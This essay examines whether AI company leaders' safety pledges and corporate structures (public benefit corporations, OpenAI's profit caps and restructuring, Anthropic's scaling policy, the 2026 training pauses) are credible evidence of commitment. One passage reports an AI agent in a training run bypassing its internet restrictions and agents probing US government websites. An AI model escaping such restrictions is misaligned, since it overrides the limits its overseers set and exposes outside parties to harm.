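# Corporate structures and public pledges as evidence of AI company leaders' commitment to safety

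## How to tell whether a leader's promise of safety is evidence of anything

A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their leaders say the technology could do enormous harm and that safety comes first. In May 2023 the heads of all three signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two of them also adopted unusual legal structures. OpenAI for some years capped what its investors could earn, and Anthropic gave a trust with no financial stake in the company the power to elect most of its board.

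Employees, regulators, investors and journalists have to decide how much weight to give AI leaders' safety pledges and corporate structures, without being able to observe the leaders' motives directly. Critics often accuse companies of safety-washing, which means presenting themselves as more committed to safety than their conduct warrants. That charge is hard to settle without a test of when a promise or a legal structure counts as evidence. Auditors, economists and lawyers have all worked on versions of this problem, mostly outside the context of AI.

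### Tone at the top

Auditors use the phrase "tone at the top" for the attitude to rules, honesty and risk that an organisation's leaders show in what they say and do. Horton's *Tone at the top* traces the phrase back at least to the report of the National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting (1987), usually called the Treadway Commission. Five American accounting bodies had sponsored the commission to find out why some companies publish fraudulent accounts. It concluded that the tone set by top management mattered more than any other factor, and that impressive written rules would not make up for a lax tone.

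Part of the evidence was a study of 119 fraud actions the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought between 1981 and 1986. Managers in those companies had repeatedly overridden the internal accounting controls. Such controls mainly govern routine transactions by junior staff, so they do little to stop someone senior enough to order an exception. The commission still wanted every public company to have a written code of conduct, but it thought the code's effect would depend above all on how the top officers and directors behaved.

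The commission's sponsors continued working together as COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations. Their 1992 framework for internal control grew out of the recommendations on tone and controls, according to Financier Worldwide's *The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations returns to its fraud roots*. COSO makes the board and senior management jointly responsible for the tone. Auditors assess it because it can worsen or ease the pressures that lead people to commit fraud, as the SEC's *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* explains. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also gives "setting the tone from the top" as an example of a healthy risk culture, ASIS International reported.

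Enron, the Texas energy company, is the usual warning against judging a company's tone from its documents. In July 2000 it issued a 64-page code of ethics with a foreword by its chairman, Kenneth Lay, but the board's earlier waiver of the company's conflict-of-interest rule was better evidence of its tone. The board granted the waiver in 1999 so that the finance chief, Andrew Fastow, could run partnerships that did business with Enron. Those partnerships helped hide the company's losses and debts, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

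*The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) examined the values that companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, advertised on their websites in 2011. About 70% claimed integrity or something close to it. The claims showed no correlation with profitability, stock market valuation or the frequency of class-action lawsuits, though companies that advertised integrity did have more satisfied customers. One explanation in the paper is that claiming a value on a website is so easy that most companies do it whatever their actual values.

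Guiso and colleagues then used a workplace-ranking institute's survey of staff at 679 companies between 2007 and 2011. Employees gave a score from 1 to 5 to each of the survey's statements, two of which were about integrity: "Management's actions match its words" and "Management is honest and ethical in its business practices". Contented staff tend to give high marks for everything, so Guiso and colleagues adjusted for answers to questions that had little to do with integrity, such as whether the workplace was physically safe. After that adjustment, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived integrity went with a rise of 0.19 standard deviations in Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets. With a different adjustment, the figure was 0.47. The link with profitability was weaker and depended on which adjustment they used.

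These correlations do not establish cause, and they come from a sample of firms that had applied to appear in a ranking of good employers. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales also tested advertised values and employees' ratings separately, each against performance. They compared the two directly in an earlier draft and reported that advertised values were uncorrelated with the values held by employees, or even by managers. Perceived integrity was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in publicly traded firms than in similar private ones, which is relevant to AI companies that sell shares to the public. It is unclear whether listing lowers integrity, because the economists had ratings from before and after the listing for only two firms, and integrity fell sharply in one and rose slightly in the other.

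### Cheap talk and costly signals

In economics, a signal is an observable act or statement from which outsiders infer something they cannot see, such as how much a leader cares about safety. Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker gives up nothing to make, whether or not it is sincere. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled it in 1982, with a well-informed sender and a receiver who has to act on the message. In their model, the receiver can learn a good deal if both parties want nearly the same outcome. As their interests diverge, the messages become vaguer, and past a certain point the receiver does best to ignore them. An AI company's leader and a regulator may both want to avoid a catastrophe, but the leader also wants investment, recruits and tolerable rules, which are reasons to sound careful whether or not one is.

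Michael Spence had described a way out in 1973, using the job market. Employers cannot see ability directly, but able people find it easier to earn a degree. If the degree costs an able person less than the higher wage is worth, and costs a less able person more, only the able will take it, and employers can infer ability from it even if the courses taught nothing useful. The same condition carries over to leaders. Let *b* be what a leader gains from being believed. A signal separates the sincere from the insincere when

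cost to a sincere leader < *b* < cost to an insincere leader.

A costly signal is an act that would require a greater sacrifice from an insincere leader than from a sincere one. A large sacrifice is not enough if both would make it equally willingly.

How much a promise reveals also depends on when its cost falls. *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, sets out four mechanisms. Two of them are "sunk costs" and "tying hands". Sunk costs are built in from the start and can't be recovered, as when a company pays for a large testing facility. Such spending shows commitment only if a leader indifferent to safety would not have spent the money. Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing or expensive to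 break. Only a leader who breaks the promise faces that penalty, which creates the difference in cost that Spence's argument needs.

The remaining two mechanisms are "installment costs" and "reducible costs". The sender pays installment costs later, for instance through continuing verification of AI systems. It pays reducible costs up front but can recover them over time, as with investment in models whose workings people can understand. Reducible costs are hard for outsiders to interpret, since a company might make the same investment to improve its product.

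CSET's examples of tying hands include public commitments to test and evaluate AI models. Such a commitment ties a company's hands only if people can tell when it skips the tests and would mind. Otherwise, the company can break its promise without consequence, so the promise is weak evidence that its leaders care about safety.

Rosenstock (2023) is more sceptical about statements, arguing in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that a declaration of ethical commitment cannot on its own signal ethical intent, because it would first have to reliably accompany ethical behaviour. Two companies can publish the same principles, only one of them sincerely, and no outsider can tell which. Even when the people who write the principles are honest about their own intentions, the document may be useless for predicting what the company will do if nothing in the company's incentives holds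 it to the text.

She recommends looking for signals that are hard to fake. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it is agile, because a slow one could not do it. Bright colours are weaker evidence that a frog is poisonous, because some harmless frogs copy them. She cautioned that a signal people reward tends to lose its meaning, as companies learn to produce it without the conduct behind it. She added that a signal's absence proves little if even a well-meaning company could not send it and stay competitive.

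Rosenstock also treated everything visible about a company as a signal, including what it leaves out and what it does without an audience in mind. Companies cannot choose which of their actions outsiders learn from. A hurried release or a run of resignations may be better evidence than an ethics charter because nobody staged it.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented, and only the arithmetic matters. Suppose an outsider starts at even odds that a certain leader is committed to safety. Of committed leaders, 95% would sign a public statement about the dangers of AI. So would 85% of uncommitted ones, because signing is free and makes them look responsible. After a signature, the probability that the leader is committed is

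0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 53%.

Now suppose that 60% of committed leaders would accept a legal structure that really bound them, against 20% of uncommitted ones. If the leader accepts it, the probability is

0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.20) = 75%.

The structure is the better evidence, even though many committed leaders would turn it down, because committed leaders are three times as likely as uncommitted ones to adopt it and only slightly more likely to sign the statement. Refusals are informative too. Almost everybody signs the statement, so it is mainly useful for the surprisingly strong evidence that a refusal provides. Only 5% of committed leaders would refuse to sign, against 15% of uncommitted ones, so after a refusal the probability that the leader is committed falls to 25%.

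This result depends heavily on the assumption that only 20% of uncommitted leaders would accept the structure. If lawyers find a clause that lets the leader cancel it at will, uncommitted leaders have much less reason to avoid it. If 55% of them would now accept, the probability that a leader who accepts is committed falls from 75% to about 52%, slightly lower than for a leader who signs the pledge. Accepting the structure is then almost no evidence of commitment, even though the structure has the same name.

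### What a public benefit corporation binds its directors to do

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company, and a stated public purpose. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, has offered this form since 2013. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter sets no weights or order of priority for the three.

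It also gives directors considerable protection. They owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit, so someone harmed by an AI system cannot sue them on the basis of the company's mission. A balancing decision satisfies their duties to the company and its shareholders if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself make a director an interested party.

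Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balancing duty. In an unlisted company, the plaintiffs must together hold at least 2% of the shares. In a listed one, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. In November 2025 The Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* put OpenAI's value at around $500 billion, 2% of which is $10 billion. A stock market listing would therefore allow many more shareholders to sue, but people with $2 million in a company's shares do not necessarily want it to earn less.

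A public benefit corporation (PBC) must report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years. It does not have to show the report to anyone else or have an outsider check it, unless its charter or bylaws require it. The subchapter also does not require a special majority to give up PBC status, so the ordinary rules for amending a charter apply. A company can choose to adopt stricter terms, and an outsider will learn more from those terms than from its PBC status.

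Courts have barely tested any of this. Delaware's first ruling on the duties of PBC directors came on 29 July 2026 (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*). A private PBC that needed money had agreed to a deal that would raise two existing investors' stake from about 25% of the stock to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, mainly complaining that the directors had not checked the market properly. In an ordinary Delaware company, directors who sell control must seek the best value for shareholders. The court held that PBC directors cannot have that as their only aim, and it dismissed the claims under the statutory protection. Because the plaintiffs were seeking more money, the case leaves open how a court would treat shareholders who sued for more caution.

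PBC status allows a board to put safety ahead of profit but does not require it to. It helps a board defend holding back a profitable AI model for six months because of a safety concern, but a board that releases the model despite the same concern has the same protection, provided that its members informed themselves and had no conflict of interest. The legal permission is also a smaller change than it sounds, because courts already defer to the everyday business judgment of directors in ordinary companies. It matters most when someone offers to buy control of the company at a high price.

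Public benefit corporation (PBC) status alone is weak evidence of a leader's commitment to safety. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) noted that shareholders generally do not prefer the form because it shifts power from them to the board. A chief executive who is not committed to safety might welcome that shift. The article also quoted Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who expects the real test to come if the public benefit turns out to be costly. Still, PBC status has some legal force, unlike the slogan "Don't Be Evil" that Google put in its 2004 share prospectus.

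### Four questions

An outsider can put the same four questions to a pledge and to a legal structure:

1. What does it cost an uncommitted leader? If the answer is nothing, or if such a leader would gain from it, most of them will go along and the signal can't separate anyone.
2. Who can undo it? A promise that its maker can withdraw quietly ties nobody's hands. One that needs the consent of people with different interests is harder to escape.
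3. Who can enforce it? Somebody has to be able to see a breach, have the standing to act on it and want to do so. Delaware gives the standing to shareholders, whose wishes may run the other way.
4. Has it held when holding was expensive? Until a company has given up money, speed or market share to keep its word, outsiders have only a forecast of what it would do.

The last question usually yields the best evidence, but that evidence comes late, so judgments of a new structure have to rest mostly on the other three. Answering those depends more on legal documents than on speeches, which makes it hard for outsiders when a company keeps the documents private.

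A good structure can outlast a sincere leader. Chief executives retire, lose power struggles and change their minds under pressure, but a rule can also bind their successors. People still have to enforce the rule, however. Managers in the Treadway Commission's cases overrode their companies' controls, and Enron's directors waived one of the company's rules. Similarly, a director who does not care about safety may never use the powers that a charter grants.

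## Judging a pledge: the 2023 extinction-risk statement and the promises that followed

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to treat the danger that AI could cause human extinction as "a global priority", alongside other large-scale threats like pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of three leading AI companies signed it: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. More than 350 other people also signed, Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Many of them were academics with no AI company to promote. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists philosophers, climate scientists and pandemic researchers alongside computer scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

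The organisers wanted to make it easier for experts to voice such fears and see how many others shared them. They explained this in a preamble more than twice as long as the statement, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, kept the statement short because a longer one can bury its message and give people small details to object to.

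No leader from Meta signed, and neither did Elon Musk. At Microsoft, the technology chief, Kevin Scott, signed, but the chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not. In the invented example in the previous section, a refusal to sign was strong evidence against a leader, but only because 95% of committed leaders signed. The real refusals are harder to interpret. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought fears of extinction were overblown, and Musk had already signed a more demanding open letter in March, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

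A leader who was not committed to safety gave up almost nothing by signing the 2023 statement. It required no action, set no deadline and named no enforcer, so signatories had nothing to undo and could not be punished for a breach. Nor could their later conduct show whether they had kept to it. The statement bound them to nothing, but its organisers never offered it as a commitment.

Altman had complained that the March letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer (2023) pointed out in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* that the May statement was hardly more nuanced but left out the pause. A person can fear extinction and still think a six-month pause unworkable, so the contrast does not show that Altman was insincere. But it does mean that outsiders can learn very little from his signature about what he would give up.

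### The charge of safety-washing

Critics of the statement made several accusations, and the evidence for each is different. One is that warnings of extinction are marketing. Meyer suspected that the lack of detail strongly appealed to two signatories, Altman and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, because the statement made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do next.

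Another is that the warnings distract people from harm that AI is already doing. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, accused "AI bros" of pointing at an imaginary monster to draw attention away from data theft, energy use and bias. Meyer also worried more about slow damage like that done by social media. This is mainly a claim about the statement's effects. A sincere warning can distract people as well as an insincere one, so even if Bender is right that people were distracted, we can't infer from that what the executives believed.

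A third accusation is that leaders talk up the danger to get rules that favour companies already in the market. A large company can afford licences and compulsory tests more easily than a start-up can. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, the newsletter writer saanyaojha described a similar suspicion as the usual response when Dario Amodei writes about risk. The writer rejected it, believing that Amodei feels a real obligation to describe what he expects. Altman had given some grounds for the suspicion on 16 May 2023, when he told a US Senate hearing that the government should license the most capable AI systems, although he also asked it to spare smaller companies.

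Later that month, Altman threatened to pull OpenAI out of the European Union over its planned AI law, which he thought went too far, and then partly withdrew the threat. He signed the extinction statement within days. The threat suggests that he did not want heavy regulation of just any kind. He may have wanted rules that OpenAI could help shape, or honestly believed that the European draft targeted the wrong things. Either way, the threat deserves more weight than the signature because it was his first public response to a law that would have bound OpenAI and cost it money.

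Defenders of the statement can fairly reply that many signatories had no commercial interest in AI. The environmentalist Bill McKibben signed even though a new cause might take attention from climate change, and told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier. Signatures like his are a reason to take the danger seriously, but they don't show what motivated the executives who also signed.

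Some executives had also voiced the fear before they had companies to promote. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalled working on AI's risks in 2016, years before Anthropic existed. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI's founding, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. These early statements are hard to explain as marketing. They are fairly good evidence that both men believed in the danger, but weaker evidence that they would sacrifice much to reduce it.

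The remaining reply is that people can hold a public admission of danger against whoever made it. At the Senate hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's 2015 words back to him. On the day the statement came out, Goudarzi asked why companies kept releasing and improving a technology they feared so gravely. Such embarrassment falls mostly on leaders who later act carelessly, so an admission does constrain them a little. But executives have an answer to Goudarzi. Amodei, for example, argues that a careful company near the front can pull its rivals towards better practices. He may be right, but an insincere leader could make the same argument.

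### Sixteen companies and their promises to the White House

More specific promises followed within weeks. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September and Apple in July 2024. Their promises included testing their models for dangerous capabilities, publishing the models' limitations, and protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The companies faced no penalty for breaking their word, and nobody had the job of monitoring them.

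Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point when its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met an indicator. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

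The average score was 53.3% and the median 50%, with a standard deviation of 19.5 percentage points. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest with 13.3%.

A company could miss a point without breaking a promise, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose details of its security. Earning a point is also weak evidence of a kept promise, since Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when the company also did something that contradicted it. Companies that made no audio or images automatically passed the indicators on labelling them. The study also does not measure what the companies would have done without the commitments, so OpenAI's high score may partly reflect things it was going to do anyway.

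The pattern of scores is more informative to an outsider than the average. Every company published its models' capabilities, which is also good advertising. Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse of their products. Eleven companies scored zero on guarding model weights, and the average was about 17%. (Wang and colleagues also give 22.9%, but that figure is impossible with eleven zeros and a top score of 66.7%.) Some of those eleven hardly develop models, and secrecy may account for other zeros. Even so, companies documented most fully what they already had a commercial reason to publicise.

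Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six arrangements for governing AI and considered voluntary company commitments the weakest in design. He included them because they are the mechanism that governs the most capable systems in practice.

### Two promises that would have been expensive to keep

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, to be used over four years. Computing power is scarce and expensive, and researchers building new products compete for it, so a leader indifferent to safety would have been reluctant to keep this promise. But OpenAI gave up nothing by making the promise, and doing so helped it recruit.

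OpenAI didn't keep the promise, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work cited in a May 2024 *Fortune* report by Jeremy Kahn. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power, and that the team's allocation never came close to 20%. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

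OpenAI's promise of computing power for its safety team was easy to break and hard to enforce. Managers could withhold the computing power without announcing it, and the team could only ask for it. Outsiders had no records to check, so they learned of the shortfall mainly from people who left the company and talked about it. Anyone offered a similar promise should ask the company to publish how much computing power its safety team receives.

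Anthropic's pledge to pause went further. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, the company promised to stop scaling up its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet the safety standards the policy set for their capabilities. A third version replaced that pledge in February 2026. The new version separated the precautions Anthropic would take regardless of what its rivals did from those it thought the whole industry should take. It promised regular public reports on risk and still provided for delay, but in narrower circumstances, chiefly when Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

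Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that the company wouldn't help anyone by stopping training models while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace, and that governments had not acted as it had once hoped.

That reasoning may be correct, but Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause is most useful to outsiders when rivals are not pausing. Anthropic withdrew the pledge without ever announcing a pause under it, so it never met the test in the fourth question, which is whether a company keeps a pledge when doing so requires a sacrifice. Asking the second question would have given some warning, since Anthropic could rewrite its own policy. In Anthropic's favour, it made the change openly and gave reasons, so employees and investors could adjust their expectations.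 OpenAI gave Superalignment's supporters no such notice.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI was the first of the two companies to announce a pause. On 18 August 2026 it disclosed that it had stopped some reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: a security incident involving the company's agents and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack skills in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

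Fortune (2026) reported that the policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, and that this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety. So OpenAI did keep a voluntary promise, at least for two weeks, despite what it described as "great cost and delays" to its research. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used by the models being monitored. This figure is unrelated to the Superalignment promise, and OpenAI will have to keep providing that computing power for as long as it keeps monitoring.

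There are reasons not to give OpenAI full credit. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company was already rewriting the policy it had just followed. TechSpot asked how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced the decision. Astra launched on 3 September, just over two weeks after the announcement, though only for a limited set of organisations at first, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Anthropic said in August that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary.

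OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September, an AI agent in a training run bypassed the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then decided to halt all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. It planned to resume after confirming the fix and testing the system further, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

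OpenAI did sacrifice something by pausing. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, reported that the company abandoned the affected training run for good, although ChatGPT and its paid services for developers carried on as normal. But an uncommitted leader would also have had strong reasons to stop. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways while searching US government websites. Another escape during those days could have brought lawsuits or government intervention. The better evidence of commitment is that OpenAI extended the pause well beyond the run that had gone wrong, because of an incident it considered less serious than earlier ones.

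On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said the delay did not follow an incident. He wanted the time to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would wait longer if it needed to.

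A leader who cared only about winning would have had less reason to make this delay than to stop after an escape, so the delay may be the better signal. But outsiders can't see Anthropic's training schedule. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, one person asked whether this was safety-washing, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose such a public deception. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from improving capabilities to safety work, but added that OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time that autumn, so Anthropic would lose less ground by waiting.

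Anthropic has begun to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as an employee. The public now relies mainly on Amodei's word, but these evaluators could answer the first commenter's question if they were able to inspect the training schedule and publish their findings.

In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues. This estimate measures the benefit to the world, not what Anthropic gives up. Releasing a model six weeks late could lose the company customers even if it hardly slows AI progress. But if research continues almost as before, Anthropic also gives up less than six weeks of its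 technical lead.

Lifland expected more from a less conspicuous measure in the same essay. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Using its own model, the group estimates that if Anthropic kept this up for as long as AI was speeding up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. But Amodei called the waiting period an experiment, so Anthropic could end it without breaking a promise.

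## Judging OpenAI's structure: the nonprofit, the profit caps and the restructuring

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2018 it published a Charter of principles, which promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it.

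Donations could not cover the computing power and salaries that OpenAI thought it needed. In March 2019 it moved most of its staff into a new for-profit company, OpenAI LP, which could take money from investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and OpenAI (2019) described several protections for the mission. Investors and employees had to accept in writing that the Charter came before their financial returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also limited what each investor could earn and assigned any excess to the nonprofit, an arrangement it called "capped profit".

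### What the profit caps cost investors

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times the money they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake earned $400 million, the investor would keep all of it, as in an ordinary company. If it earned $3 billion, the nonprofit would receive the $2 billion above the cap.

Very few investments return 100 times their cost, so the cap took nothing from investors unless OpenAI was extraordinarily successful. Offering it in 2019 therefore required little sacrifice, and a leader with little interest in safety might have done so just to attract idealistic recruits. Giving a nonprofit's board control of the company was a larger concession, because from the first day the board could turn down profitable business.

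OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which became OpenAI's main backer that year, was not in the first round, so the 100-fold cap did not automatically apply to it. The blog post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently for new investors. It also cites 2023 reports in *The Information* and *The Economist* that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, an increase OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate a cap grows about sixfold in ten years, so a limit of nine times the investment would become about 56 times. OpenAI negotiated the caps privately, so outsiders could not tell how tight they were.

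### The board dismisses Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. It said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors but gave no examples. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Investors also pressed the board to take Altman back. He returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

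The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its work. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings.

One of the quarrels behind that breakdown was about a paper on safety co-written by Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman. *Decoding Intentions*, a CSET report on costly signals published the month before the vote, praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot, Claude, and so avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have spurred. *The New York Times* reported that Altman told colleagues by email that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI while American regulators were investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as academic work.

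Toner said in 2024 that Altman had then lied to other directors to try to get her off the board, and that he had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Two members of the new board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, publicly rejected the account of events at the company given by Toner and another former director. If Toner is right, the review's distinction between trust and safety doesn't fully hold, because directors can't oversee safety if the chief executive gives them unreliable information.

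Nonprofit control had worked legally, since the directors were entitled to dismiss Altman and no court overruled them, but many people concluded that it had failed. The directors lost because the people OpenAI depended on could leave or withhold money. Employees also owned stakes in the for-profit company, and some were about to sell part of them in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion. Charities that later petitioned California's attorney general thought this explained the staff's support for Altman. OpenAI answered in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that nothing supported the claim. Whatever the employees' motives, the 2019 design had given them a financial reason to resist the board that was supposed to protect the mission.

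The episode does not show whether the board could have stopped a dangerous model, because the board had not tried to stop one. Employees who rebelled over an unexplained dismissal might have accepted a delay backed by evidence of danger. We also don't know how Altman would have responded to an order to hold a model back. But a board that can't dismiss the chief executive in practice has less control over safety than its legal documents give it.

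### From ending nonprofit control to keeping it

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a charity working on health care, education and science. In April 2025 a coalition called Not For Private Gain, which included former OpenAI staff, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. Charities, foundations and labour leaders sent their own petition to California's attorney general the same month.

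The attorneys general had authority over the restructuring because OpenAI was a charity. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI reversed its position and said the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to prompting by the two attorneys general. The reversal is weak evidence of commitment, because these officials could have sued to block the deal, and so even a leader who did not care about the mission would have had good reason to back down.

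The recapitalisation that OpenAI completed on 28 October 2025 removed the profit caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new public benefit corporation, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Microsoft received about 27%, worth $135 billion.

OpenAI defended the restructuring by arguing that it could not pursue its mission without more money. It told California's attorney general that many potential investors had turned it down because it could not offer them ordinary shares, and that others had made their funding conditional on a new structure. Meta was planning to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year and Google $75 billion. OpenAI argued that if it fell behind, companies with no charitable mission might control AGI. Altman said the profit caps had made sense when one company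 looked likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors.

Critics doubted that the profit caps were the obstacle to fundraising. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* pointed out that the caps affect investors only if OpenAI does extraordinarily well, so fighting them made sense only if investors now saw a real chance of that. The article also quoted the economist Luigi Zingales, who thought that a 100-fold cap hardly limited fundraising and that the real purpose of the restructuring was to overrule the mission. His argument fits the first funding round better than later ones, whose caps were apparently below tenfold.

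OpenAI's own account partly supports its critics. If the old structure was driving investors away, then OpenAI gave up much of it when keeping it would have cost the company funding. A leader committed to safety might have done the same, believing that the mission required a company at the frontier. SoftBank approved the last $22.5 billion of its investment as the restructuring went through, which supports OpenAI's claim that some of its funding depended on the restructuring but does not show that the mission depended on it.

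Whether the nonprofit gained or lost financially depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Before the change it reportedly held about 2% of the company, plus the right to everything above the caps. To simplify, suppose it would have received nothing until investors and employees had reached caps adding up to *C*, and everything after that. If *V* is the total the company eventually pays out, the new 26% stake is worth more to the nonprofit when

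0.26*V* > *V* − *C*, which means *V* < *C* ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35*C*.

OpenAI has not disclosed the caps, but if they totaled $1 trillion, the nonprofit would receive more under the new structure as long as payouts stayed below about $1.35 trillion. If payouts reached $5 trillion, it would receive $1.3 trillion plus any value from the warrant, compared with $4 trillion under the caps. The restructuring therefore left the nonprofit better off in most ordinary outcomes but much worse off in the one the caps were meant for, in which AGI makes OpenAI richer than any company in history.

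### What the attorneys general obtained

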